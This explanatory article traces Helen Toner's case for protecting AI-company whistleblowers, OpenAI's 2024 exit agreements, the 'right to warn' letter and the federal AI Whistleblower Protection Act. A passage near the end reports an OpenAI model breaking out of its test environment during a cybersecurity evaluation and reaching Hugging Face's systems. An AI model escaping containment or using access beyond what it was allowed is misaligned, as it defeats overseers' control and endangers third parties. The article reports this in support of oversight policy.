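# Helen Toner on whistleblower protections and AI employees' right to warn

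## OpenAI's exit agreements, the "right to warn" letter and the gap in the law

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023. She left after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. She argues that people who work at AI companies should be able to report serious dangers without being punished by their employers, and in April 2026 she asked Congress to pass a bill that would protect them.

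Whistleblower protections are legal rules that forbid employers to retaliate against workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and threats. The debate over how far these rules should reach in the AI industry took shape in May and June 2024. In May a journalist disclosed the terms that OpenAI imposed on departing staff. In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn", meaning the freedom to report serious risks even when nobody has broken a law.

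### How the exit agreements worked

An exit agreement is the contract a company asks a departing employee to sign. On 17 May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described OpenAI's in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She reported that it barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company's value they had already earned. In a second article, on 22 May, Vox put OpenAI's value at about $80 billion and noted that its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity.

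An exit letter and a contract titled "General Release", both from OpenAI (2024), show how the company made keeping vested equity conditional on signing an exit agreement. In the letter, OpenAI confirmed the resignation and told the employee that units of equity would stop vesting on the last day of work, which is ordinary. But to keep the units that had already vested, the employee had to sign a release of claims within 60 days. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue over things that happened during the job, and companies often offer severance pay in exchange. OpenAI offered nothing new, since the only "consideration" (what one side gives in return for the other's promises) listed in the contract's first clause was that the employee would keep equity vested before leaving.

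In exchange, the employee agreed to a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of facts that are already public. It covered disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date and no exception for true statements. A confidentiality clause covered much more than trade secrets, the commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects from misuse. OpenAI's list of proprietary information included policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". The employee also waived existing legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.

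The employee also promised to keep the terms of the contract confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. The wording of this version covers the terms and the settlement amount, which is slightly narrower than the ban Piper reported on acknowledging the agreement. A former employee would have found it hard to use that difference, because explaining their silence by mentioning a ban on criticism would have disclosed one of the terms. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity and its legal fees, even long after the employee had signed.

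The deadlines added pressure, because the employee had 60 days to satisfy the equity condition but the release became void unless signed within seven. Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases and reported that OpenAI resisted requests for more time. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

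Most departing employees signed. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him different papers that dropped the threat to cancel his equity but warned that he could not take part in future tender offers. Because OpenAI is a private company, its employees cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange and depend on these occasional sales, which the company organises. If excluded, he might have had no way to turn his equity into money.

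OpenAI's terms still allowed a former employee to file charges with a state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, but the employee gave up any money the agency might win on their behalf. The restrictions were therefore strictest for speech to the press, researchers and the public.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. On 11 May, after the user simeon_c proposed that donors compensate him, he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he had given up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. In reply to another reader, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 given up.

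AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, puts the equity at nearly $2 million in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, and cites press estimates of between $1.7 million and $2 million. At a ratio of 85 to 15, those estimates imply that the family kept roughly $300,000 to $350,000. The figures are approximate because nobody can price shares in a private company exactly.

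He wrote that he refused because he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. His refusal did not affect the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI, so he could give his opinion of the company but could not lawfully publish, say, an internal safety test to support it.

He appears not to have lost the money in the end. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's first article. The company then told all its former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so. The $2 million is better understood as the amount he believed he was giving up when he made the decision. That belief is what matters for the effect on other employees, because a threat can keep people silent even if the company never carries it out.

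### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI changed its position in stages over about a week. After the 17 May article, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May Altman acknowledged on social media that the exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation". He apologised and said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it.

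The documents cast doubt on that last statement. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter with the 60-day condition. Altman himself had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, on 10 April 2023. Vox found that those papers contained the 60-day rule and a clause giving the company absolute discretion over who could sell. Altman's signature shows that he approved papers containing the clauses, though not that he read them. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before.

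On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. The next day it told each former employee in a message that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

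This was a substantial retreat, but duties of confidentiality continued. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others in tender offers and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not guarantee it. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, while only five have publicly confirmed their release. This doesn't show whether the others were released, since most people who receive a letter from a former employer do not announce it.

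### The letter of 4 June 2024

Less than two weeks after the memo, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, including all four current employees, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic, another developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

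The signatories argued from a difference in knowledge. AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but they had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, the signatories wrote, employees were among the few people able to hold them to account. They asked companies for four commitments:

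- **No ban on criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and it would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
- **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, through a process whose anonymity they could verify.
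- **Open criticism.** Employees could also raise concerns with the public, provided that they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- **No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort.** A company would not punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The request about confidential information is the most far-reaching, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They said people should not release such information unnecessarily. If a company had an adequate anonymous channel, people should use it first and go public only if it failed. If it had no such channel, they should remain free to go public directly. This gave companies a reason to build a good internal process, since having one could delay public disclosure. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, or how long an employee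 must wait before concluding that it has failed.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to an anonymous staff hotline, which had existed since April, according to AIWI. A company hotline would meet only part of the signatories' request for an anonymous channel, because they also wanted access to regulators and an outside body.

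### Reporting a crime and reporting a danger

All four requests went to companies, which were free to refuse them. The signatories asked for voluntary commitments because they thought the law would not help. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The law at the time supports their claim. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important statute for staff at frontier AI companies was section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. It does not protect workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

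In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the legal researchers Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine safety test shows that, with some manipulation, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her. Her legal protection depends on whether the company's conduct was illegal. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that covers the conduct, but before one, its illegality is very uncertain. To know whether she could safely report the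 results, she would have to settle a legal question that experts might dispute.

The same authors expect such cases to be common in a new industry, because law tends to lag behind technology. They give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999, before anyone knew whether its practices were legal. By the time the courts had decided, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. Courts held these lawful until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005.

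AI employees had some other protection in 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs a whistleblower programme that has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2012. But *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes workers who must either rely on a patchwork of state laws or try to make their concerns relevant to securities legislation. In the hypothetical case, securities law might apply if the company's false public statements misled investors. It probably would not apply if the company had been candid about the danger and released the model anyway. Judge-made law adds little because it too generally covers only reports of legal violations, as the labour-law blog OnLabor notes.

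American law protects people who report dangers in other settings. Bullock and Arnold point out that federal employees may disclose a "substantial and specific" danger and that railroad workers may report hazardous safety conditions. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill whose central feature is a similar standard for AI companies.

Contracts widen the gap. OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 changed its own practice but not the law, so another company could still write the same terms. Anthropic had used nondisparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. According to AIWI, one of its co-founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. That month, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had broken federal whistleblower law.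 No result of the complaint is publicly known. Courts might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold observe that the prospect of a lawsuit can deter people even when the company would probably lose.

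## Toner's case for protecting employees who raise safety concerns

In May 2024, speaking as a former OpenAI director, Toner described how little the board could find out about the company and how much some of its staff feared the chief executive. In testimony to Congress in May 2025 and April 2026, she argued as a policy researcher that government and the public need to see more of what frontier AI companies are doing, and that reports from employees are one way to achieve this. The 2026 testimony mentions her years on the board only in one sentence of biography, so her policy argument does not formally depend on what happened there.

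### What she reported from the board

Toner's first long interview after OpenAI closed its inquiry into Altman's dismissal was The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), published on 28 May. OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for putting the company's public mission ahead of profit, and Toner said Altman had made that job very difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying outright. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She said he also gave them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well these worked or what might need to change.

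The example about safety processes is the most relevant to whistleblowing. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main source of information about the company". If he is unreliable, the directors need someone below him who is willing to contradict him.

Toner said that two executives only began telling directors in October 2023 about experiences with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". They described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documentation. Toner added that the executives had since tried to minimise what they had said.

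Toner again cited fear when the host asked why most of the staff had wanted Altman to return. She said people at the company had seen him retaliate against others for past criticism and expected him to make their lives miserable if he stayed in power. That made it hard for them to object once colleagues began calling for his return. She also said that staff heard the only alternative to his immediate return was the company's destruction, and that some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer.

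Toner knew firsthand what Altman and the executives had told the board. She knew about retaliation from other people, and she described no specific case of it in the interview. She also used "retaliation" to mean punishment for criticizing Altman, which is broader than punishment for reporting a danger. The executives' complaints, as she relayed them, concerned his honesty and his treatment of people. A law protecting workers who report risks to the public might not have covered those complaints.

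Toner said that reporting had shown that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had fired him. Paul Graham, its co-founder, denied this, and had told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on the interview, considered the episode a grey area because Altman apparently had to choose between two jobs. Toner was repeating press reports, so the dispute does little to weaken her account of meetings she attended.

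### The argument against self-governance

At about the same time, The Economist published an article by Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes its central claim that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Toner and McCauley wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, it would have been OpenAI. Since OpenAI had failed, they argued, nobody should expect companies with weaker safeguards to succeed.

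The argument depends on profit having caused the failure, but the interview leaves room for another cause. Toner said the trouble "isn't a new problem for Sam" and cited complaints from managers at his first start-up. If his conduct explains most of what went wrong, OpenAI's history is weaker evidence about companies run by other people. Both explanations could be true, since the coming tender offer gave employees a financial reason to want him back whatever he had done, but Toner does not separate their effects in the interview.

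The board's own mistakes may also have been a cause. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the directors meant well but were wrong to dismiss Altman. He also argued that they owed staff and other stakeholders a clear and convincing explanation, which they never gave. If the board had explained itself, it might have prevailed despite the same profit incentives.

### OpenAI's reply

Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, responded to the interview in a statement, which the host read at the end. He said he was disappointed that Toner continued "to revisit these issues". He said an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the old board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. He also said that more than 95% of employees,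 including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept the claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews, including with Toner and McCauley, and had reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The two directors said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

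The finding about motives does not address Toner's charge that Altman had misled the board. A board can dismiss a chief executive for that without any concern about a particular product. Some of the inaccurate information was about safety processes, but her complaint was that it was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 summary of the review that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". One reader of Mowshowitz's commentary argued that lying to a board surely would mandate removal, which suggests that the reviewers found no proof of it. The same reader noted that Toner and McCauley had published no evidence of outright lies, which remains the main weakness in Toner's account of Altman's honesty.

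Taylor's statement doesn't address Toner's claim that staff feared retaliation, and neither do the passages from the Economist reply that readers quoted under the commentary. Frightened and loyal employees would both have signed the petition, so the 95% figure neither supports nor refutes her claim.

### The exit agreements and the letter

Toner did not mention OpenAI's exit agreements in the interview. She may not have had the chance, because Piper's first article appeared on 17 May and Toner posted on 28 May that the recording was a few weeks old. Hetzner discusses both the agreements and Toner's remarks but quotes no view of hers on the agreements. Her name is not among the signatories or the three endorsers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. No direct comment by her on the agreements or the letter has been found, although her newsletter, social media posts or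 later interviews may contain one.

In the interview, Toner was most interested in policies "shedding light" on what AI can do, such as a federal requirement that companies report certain information about their most advanced systems, and public funding for the science of measuring AI. She did not propose whistleblower protections, but her later case for them grew out of the same concern with information.

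### Security and transparency: the House testimony of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 Toner appeared before a House subcommittee seeking ways to protect American AI companies from Chinese theft. The setting was unpromising for an argument about disclosure. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), chair Darrell Issa opened by warning against forcing companies to reveal trade secrets "under the guise of transparency".

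Toner opens her written testimony, which CSET published, by saying that national security requires the government both to protect the trade secrets of leading AI companies and to understand and monitor what those companies are building. She told the subcommittee that her most important point was that these aims need not conflict. In her spoken statement, she listed the areas where transparency was most needed, ending with "whistleblower protections for their employees", and said that her written testimony set them out. She also recommended that Congress use existing powers or create new ones to see more of the most advanced systems. She said new legislation could require transparency or protect whistleblowers, but at this point she presented such a law as one option and did not name a bill.

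John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more cautious on the same panel. He said many transparency obligations would implicate trade secrets and some would not. He thought rules could generally avoid the problem, though the answer depended on the sector. His example of a bad rule was a revoked executive order that would have made some companies tell the government how they protected their models. He argued that hackers would break into a database of this information and then have a list of targets.

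Toner proposed handling such conflicts by limiting who receives the information. Companies could pass it to the government through secure channels, or show it only to independent auditors working on site under a nondisclosure agreement.

### The Senate testimony of April 2026

Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), given on 22 April, adapts the House text. Its main subject is distillation, the use of one AI model's outputs to train another, which American companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing without permission. Whistleblowing comes up in a section headed "An Aside" and in the last recommendation. CSET's (2026) press release about the hearing does not mention it. However, the committee's chair, Grassley, is the sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

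Toner starts with the companies' own statements. They say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as human experts in many fields, and their chief executives expect it within two to five years. Their published safety policies describe severe risks, including help with bioterrorism and systems that escape human control. In the past, she writes, governments and closely associated firms developed technologies this strategically important. Private companies now develop frontier AI, and Congress and the executive branch see little of the work. She regards disclosure rules as a minimal response that experts with very different politics agree on, and cites an article by Dean Ball and Kokotajlo as an example.

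Disclosure can go to the public, the government or a third-party auditor. Telling the public does most to close the gap in knowledge, but it is unsuitable for commercially sensitive information or matters of national security. Telling the government works better for results such as a model's ability to assist with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. A third-party auditor can check sensitive claims while the company keeps control of most of the information. Toner had told the House subcommittee that with an auditor "you're not just taking the company's word for everything".

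She then lists five kinds of information that would be valuable to share:

- results of tests of what models can do and what risks they pose, which companies now release when and how they find convenient
- the goals a company trains its models to pursue, for example how a model should weigh free speech against avoiding hate speech
- a company's analysis of why it believes its risk management is sufficient, sometimes called a safety case
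- data on how much a company uses AI in its own work and how close it is to automating AI research, which many researchers think could set off a runaway acceleration
- whistleblower reports

Toner argues that if companies want to claim that they are building the most world-changing technology ever, "their employees should be able to share concerns about risks to public safety" without fear of the consequences. A company that advertises the scale of its technology can hardly call its employees' worries trivial. She adds that existing laws leave AI whistleblowing largely unprotected, a gap also described in the June 2024 letter.

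Her seventh recommendation is that Congress pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and look for other ways to make frontier AI companies more transparent. She writes that the bill would significantly improve employees' ability to share information about "concerning practices inside their companies". Meanwhile, Congress could ask companies whether they are keeping their voluntary promises to share safety information. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over private industry, to require information through secure channels.

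### Do safety reports expose trade secrets?

Toner asks the senators to note "how little these categories overlap" with the trade secrets companies most need to protect. She sorts those secrets into the models themselves, the private techniques used to design and train them, the training data, and the hardware, with chip designs the most sensitive part. Most of these secrets concern how to build a model, while the information she wants disclosed is mainly about what a model does and how its developer manages the risks. Learning that a model had failed a safety test would not enable a rival to rebuild it.

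The distinction is convincing for test results, training goals and safety cases. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a version of the goals they set for their models, which they would be unlikely to do if it helped their competitors much. The thefts Toner describes also look different from a safety report. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and extracted details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips.

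Whistleblower reports fit the claim less well than the rest of the list. A company can prepare a safety case in advance and remove the sensitive passages, but nobody can know beforehand what an employee will need to report. Toner observes that a valuable technique may take up "perhaps a single sentence". Suppose an engineer believes that a new training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. She could hardly explain the danger without describing the method, which may be what the company most wants to keep from its rivals.

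The risk depends on who receives the report, and Toner does not say which of her three audiences whistleblowers should tell. Reporting to a secure government office would expose the engineer's company to much less risk than reporting to a newspaper. Toner also points out that the companies already hold sensitive information where spies can reach it, so a disclosure should be judged by the risk it adds. Villasenor's warning about hacked databases still applies, but a report about one danger is a less valuable target for hackers than a register of every company's defences.

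### What an employee adds to mandatory reporting

Whistleblower protections would still be useful if the law forced companies to publish test results and safety cases, because a company writes its own reports. It chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. An outsider may have no way to notice an omission, but an employee who ran the tests can compare the report with what happened. Toner's experience on OpenAI's board illustrates the problem. The directors had formal authority over Altman and a right to ask him questions, but by her account they received inaccurate information about safety processes. Regulators, who are further from the company, would be easier to mislead.

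Employees can also raise concerns before an incident happens. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident-reporting rule would apply only after the breach. An employee who saw the risk beforehand could have warned a government body, but might not have been legally protected.

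Figures from fraud cases suggest that such tips can matter a great deal. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers' tips account for around 70% of the civil funds that the United States recovered in fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The comparison with AI is loose, however. Fraud against the government is illegal and leaves a trail of payments, and whistleblowers who expose it can receive a share of the money. Someone who warns that a model is dangerous is predicting a harm, often one not yet defined in law, and may be wrong.

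Tips are also irregular, because they depend on an employee noticing something and deciding to take the risk of reporting it. They therefore cannot give a government the steady picture of AI progress that Toner wants. They work best alongside required reports, because employees can then contradict specific claims their company has published.

### From one company to a general rule

Toner's account of OpenAI supports the fairly narrow conclusion that senior people at one prominent company kept serious complaints from the board until they felt able to speak. According to her, some staff stayed silent out of fear. Her account also suggests that an internal channel may not be enough. The executives eventually reached the directors, who believed them and removed Altman, but he was back within days. An employee watching this would have had reason to doubt that telling the board about a danger would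 change anything.

The exit agreements are stronger evidence that OpenAI discouraged criticism, because they are documents and don't depend on anyone's memory of Altman. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on control of highly capable AI, provides some support for the argument about profit. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". All of this evidence concerns OpenAI. Toner offers no evidence of retaliation at Google, Anthropic or xAI in her 2026 testimony, and Anthropic's former nondisparagement terms do not show that anyone there was punished.

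Congress does not have to show that most AI companies retaliate before it forbids retaliation, though, provided that the ban puts little burden on companies that behave well. LawAI argues that such protections are "minimally burdensome" and easy to implement and enforce. Whether that is right depends on what the law lets employees disclose, and to whom.

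## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

In April 2026, Toner asked Congress to pass the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a ten-page U.S. Senate bill. The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report certain AI problems to the government or inside the company, and it would give those workers a way to claim compensation. It would not require AI companies to test their models, publish anything or set up a reporting office.

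### What a worker could report

The bill covers two kinds of problem. The first, an "AI security vulnerability," is "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The technology has to match or exceed the state of the art, so this part of the bill concerns frontier AI. A badly protected server holding a five-year-old model probably would not qualify.

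An "AI violation" can be a breach of any federal law or regulation during the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Because this second kind of violation doesn't have to be illegal, the bill would fill the main gap in existing law. Both kinds cover more than frontier AI, but the bill excludes common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors.

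Courts have applied the same "substantial and specific danger" standard to federal employees for decades and, according to Tech Policy Press, have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. But Bullock and Arnold expect that the standard would probably not cover reports of highly speculative future harms.

The bill protects any worker who "reasonably believes" that they are reporting a vulnerability or a violation, even if an investigation later finds nothing wrong. This matters in AI safety because experts often disagree about how dangerous a system is.

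### Whom the bill protects, and whom they may tell

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, so the ban on retaliation would apply to OpenAI and also to a hospital that uses AI.

A worker may report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress without first reporting internally. They may also report to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate or deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who testify in or assist official investigations.

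The list does not include journalists, campaign groups or the general public. The bill also does not mention company directors, to whom OpenAI's executives complained about Altman in 2023. A court might decide that an outside director counts as someone "working for the employer", but the wording is ambiguous.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, which could be a problem when a report contains a trade secret. As LawAI explains, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The bill does not extend that immunity to reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation. A company could therefore argue that an engineer who described a secret training method to a regulator while reporting such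 a danger had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. A court might well reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

### Retaliation, complaints and remedies

The Act would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a worker for making a protected report, or from discriminating against them "in any other manner" in the terms of their employment. The ban would also cover the terms of "post-employment", so it would still apply after the worker leaves.

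A worker who suffers retaliation first complains to the Secretary of Labor, following the procedure of an existing whistleblower law for the aviation industry. If the Secretary has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury. The worker has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, but not that it was the only reason. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) count this standard among the bill's strengths in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

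The time limits are less clear. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned, or should have learned, the relevant facts. No one can sue after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing a lawsuit until the later of the first two deadlines. Read literally, the wording bars a lawsuit once either period ends, but then the ten-year limit would have no effect, which supports their interpretation. The difference could be important because people usually know at once that they have lost their job, so the literal reading could give them three years to sue rather than six.

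A much shorter deadline may matter more in practice. The aviation law gives workers 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the bill requires everyone to file there first. If the same deadline applies under the bill, as its wording suggests, an employee who waited four months could lose the case before the longer limits became relevant.

A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer who lost 18 months of a $300,000 salary could receive $900,000 in back pay before interest. The Labor Department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for a useful tip. Sophie Luskin, a technology policy researcher, wrote in Tech Policy Press that Congress usually offers such rewards only when it sets standards for a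 whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before they seek relief. A company could still write a lifelong nondisparagement clause, like OpenAI's in 2024, and try to enforce it against a former employee who criticised the company in a newspaper, but the clause could not remove the protection for a report to Congress.

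### A skipped safety test

Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a new model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. No law required the test, and she has signed a nondisparagement clause.

Because the company broke no law, she has to rely on its failure to respond appropriately to a danger. A skipped test is hard to use as evidence of this, since nobody knows what it would have shown. If the previous model came close to giving dangerous help and the new one is much more capable, she can point to a specific danger and argue that releasing the model untested was an inadequate response. Her position is weaker if she knows only that the company missed a step in its usual procedure. Luskin wants Congress to expand the definition of an AI violation to include a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols, and cites employees' complaints to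 the press about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni.

If the engineer's belief is reasonable, the bill would bar the company from punishing her for telling her manager or for going straight to a congressional office. The bill names members and committees of Congress but not their staff, although a report to a senator's office is hard to separate from a report to the senator. The company could not use the nondisparagement clause to take away her protection in either case.

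If she told only a journalist, the company could dismiss her without violating the bill, and she would need some other law to defend herself if the company sued her over the clause. If she told both a congressional office and a journalist and was then dismissed, the two sides would probably argue about why. The company would say it objected only to the newspaper story, and she would have to show that her report to Congress contributed to the dismissal.

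### How state laws compare

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects fewer people than the federal bill and sets a much higher threshold for danger. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the two texts for OnLabor, concludes that SB 53 does not go far enough and that Congress should pass the federal bill. According to LawAI, Illinois's whistleblower law applies to workers in every industry.

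| | Federal bill | California's SB 53 | Illinois's general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors in any industry | California employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees in any industry |
| What danger they must believe exists | A substantial and specific danger to which the company has failed to respond appropriately | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
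| Whom they may tell | Federal officials, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or others who can act | Certain federal officials, the Attorney General and certain colleagues | A relatively wide range of recipients |

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of its other provisions, and it prevents companies from using contracts to block protected reports. An early draft that LawAI reviewed had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not explicitly mention contracts. The final law improved on both points but dropped the draft's coverage of contractors and unpaid advisers.

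Under SB 53, the engineer's protection would depend on her job. The law lists biological weapons among the causes of catastrophic risk, so a member of the safety team might be protected, but a colleague who writes training software probably would not. The catastrophic-risk threshold also excludes many serious harms. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot creates emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes. This would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in California, but it would be a danger to public health under the federal bill.

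New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers. A breach of either violates state law, but it does not count as an AI violation under the federal bill unless the same conduct also breaks federal law or creates a substantial and specific danger. An employee who reports such a breach might therefore depend on her state's whistleblower law for protection. Tech Policy Press describes New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, but the Illinois law is another exception.

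### Criticism of the drafting

Bullock and Arnold judge the bill favourably and find that it meets almost all the criteria LawAI had set out. It does not follow LawAI's recommendation to create a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated government office. Without one, an employee worried about biological weapons would have to work out which agency could understand the report and keep it secure. LawAI argued that a single official channel would solve both problems and might ease companies' fears about trade secrets.

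Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to pass the bill, but they would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition, and that it would force an employee to show both a danger and an inadequate response. An employer could claim to have responded by taking any measure, even a cosmetic one. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief on both points. But it does not define an appropriate response. In the engineer's case, the company might say that it had added a filter for questions about biology, and she could not know in advance whether a court would consider that enough.

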